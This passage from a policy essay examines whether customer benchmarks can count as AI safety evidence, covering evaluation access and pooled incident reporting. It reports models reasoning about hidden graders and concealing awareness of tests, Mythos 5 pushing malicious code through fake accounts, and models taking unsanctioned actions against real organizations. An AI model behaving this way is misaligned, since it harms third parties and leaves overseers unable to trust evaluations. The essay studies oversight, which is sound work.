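The closest figures come from the training of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had another model flag transcripts in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. It did so in most of the long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. In tasks that trained honesty, harmlessness and similar qualities, the rate was around 5% at the end of that stage. Like the coding tasks, a customer's coding benchmark has a codebase, a request and hidden tests, so it may lead a model to reason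 about grading more often than a conversation about ethics would.

A model can think about a grader without suspecting a safety test, and Anthropic doesn't believe that most of the flagged cases involved cheating. A model that expects hidden tests may just write more careful code. Even then, its work in the benchmark would be better than its work for users.

These figures also include only what the model wrote down. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found some awareness of tests that the model had not mentioned. A drop in how often a model says it suspects a test is therefore hard to interpret. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that Opus 5 mentioned tests less often than earlier models but was slightly better at identifying them.

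After Mythos 5 misbehaved in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the institute both found it more aggressive than the other models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models did better. Training may have improved the newer models, or the models may have recognized that they were being tested. If specialists who studied the case closely could disagree about this, a customer that sees only a model's answers has little chance of settling such a question.

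Customers could run an experiment that most outside evaluators can't. A company could take a few hundred requests that users have already made, rerun them in its benchmark harness, and compare how the model behaves in the two settings. If the model made unrequested edits in 8% of the live sessions and 3% of the reruns, the company would have reason to suspect that its benchmark makes the model look better behaved than it is. It would first have to check that the harness gave the model the same tools and the same chances to overstep. The method would work for common habits but not for failures that happen once in 10,000 tasks.

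### What severe risks require of an evaluator

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, sets out what outside evaluators need to assess the most serious risks. The table compares this with a review of Anthropic's August report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, and with what a customer in an early-access program usually gets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the review, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

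| | EU Code | METR's October review | Early-access customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Includes the model version with the fewest safeguards | Anthropic's internal report only | A pre-release version with safeguards |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most serious risks | A "relatively lightweight" review | A few days |
| Independence | No financial or operational dependence on the developer | Anthropic could veto or redact the review | Buys from the developer, and may depend on it |

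METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the launch. Many specialists have had much less time. The UK institute got eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, according to miclchen. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop its experiments.

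METR's October review falls short of the Code in a different way, because the reviewers judged Anthropic's argument without testing a model themselves. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact. The review is good evidence that an outsider can publicly criticize a developer's reasoning, but much weaker evidence of how the models behave.

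METR had the expertise to find gaps in the argument and had disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Even an excellent coding benchmark would not have given a customer a basis for that judgment.

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and quotes a policy chief at Hugging Face, who considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. Repeatable tests are the only one of the three that many customers already have.

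However, assessors with more access also see more that they can't publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers this, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Customers quoted on a launch page can rarely add what the developer left out.

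A buyer wants finished work, so its benchmark usually treats a refusal as a failure, as Zapier's did with Claude Opus 5.5. That is fair in a test of office automation. But if such scores counted as safety evidence, a developer could make its model look safer by weakening its safeguards.

Asking ordinary companies to test for severe risks would also be unwise, because even experts have had accidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the public version's safeguards. A software company with no security team could cause more harm with such a test than it prevented.

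### Pooling incident and regression reports

Customers could still help by sending what they notice to a public body with the expertise to investigate it, such as the UK institute or CAISI in the United States. A company would report any serious unintended action, along with the model version, the harness, the agent's permissions, and the relevant logs. Every three months it would also report how many tasks its agents had attempted and whether a new model had done worse on a fixed set of tests, which the company could keep private.

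Painter (2026) argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. Pooling test results would supply some of these facts and reveal changes too small for one company to detect. Suppose a new model raises the rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 3%. A company with 120 questions would expect about four unsafe answers instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Fifty such companies would together expect 180 instead of 60, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if their questions were not near copies of each other.

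The public body would have to require reports from companies that found no change. Otherwise the pool would be skewed toward bad news, just as launch pages are skewed toward good news. It would also need to record who supplied the software around the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems. All four happened in tests built by one partner, which had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Four such reports would reflect one faulty setup as well as the models' behavior.

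Confidentiality could keep useful reports out of the pool. Anthropic writes that it could not describe two further observations by partners testing Fable 5.1 because it needed a third party's approval. Participants could agree in advance to let the public body publish a description without naming the company. Readers could sometimes still identify the company, since only a few companies do certain kinds of work.

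Most customers have no duty to report the faults they find, although EU deployers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents. A voluntary pool would probably attract careful companies first and miss the careless ones. Developers could require reports as a condition of early access, but a company that depends on a developer might then play down the faults. It would be better for companies to report straight to the public body, with a copy to the developer so that it can fix the fault.

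Pooling the reports wouldn't solve the problem of access. Most would arrive after a model's release, too late to inform the decision to launch it, and they would come from people using the version with safeguards. Specialists would still have to make the case for the danger claim. They could use the reports to choose what to test next, and any newly reported way around a restriction would be worth trying on the version without safeguards.

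The hardest objection to answer is that customers may miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four cases. It found the fourth only after coming across more transcripts while preparing material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first pass had flagged. Very few customers could search on that scale, so a quarter with no reported incidents might mean only that nobody had looked.

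The public body could measure this by arranging with each company's management to plant a few harmless, invented incidents in the logs. If the companies reported six out of 20, they were probably missing more than half of the real incidents too, and perhaps a larger share of those a model had tried to hide.
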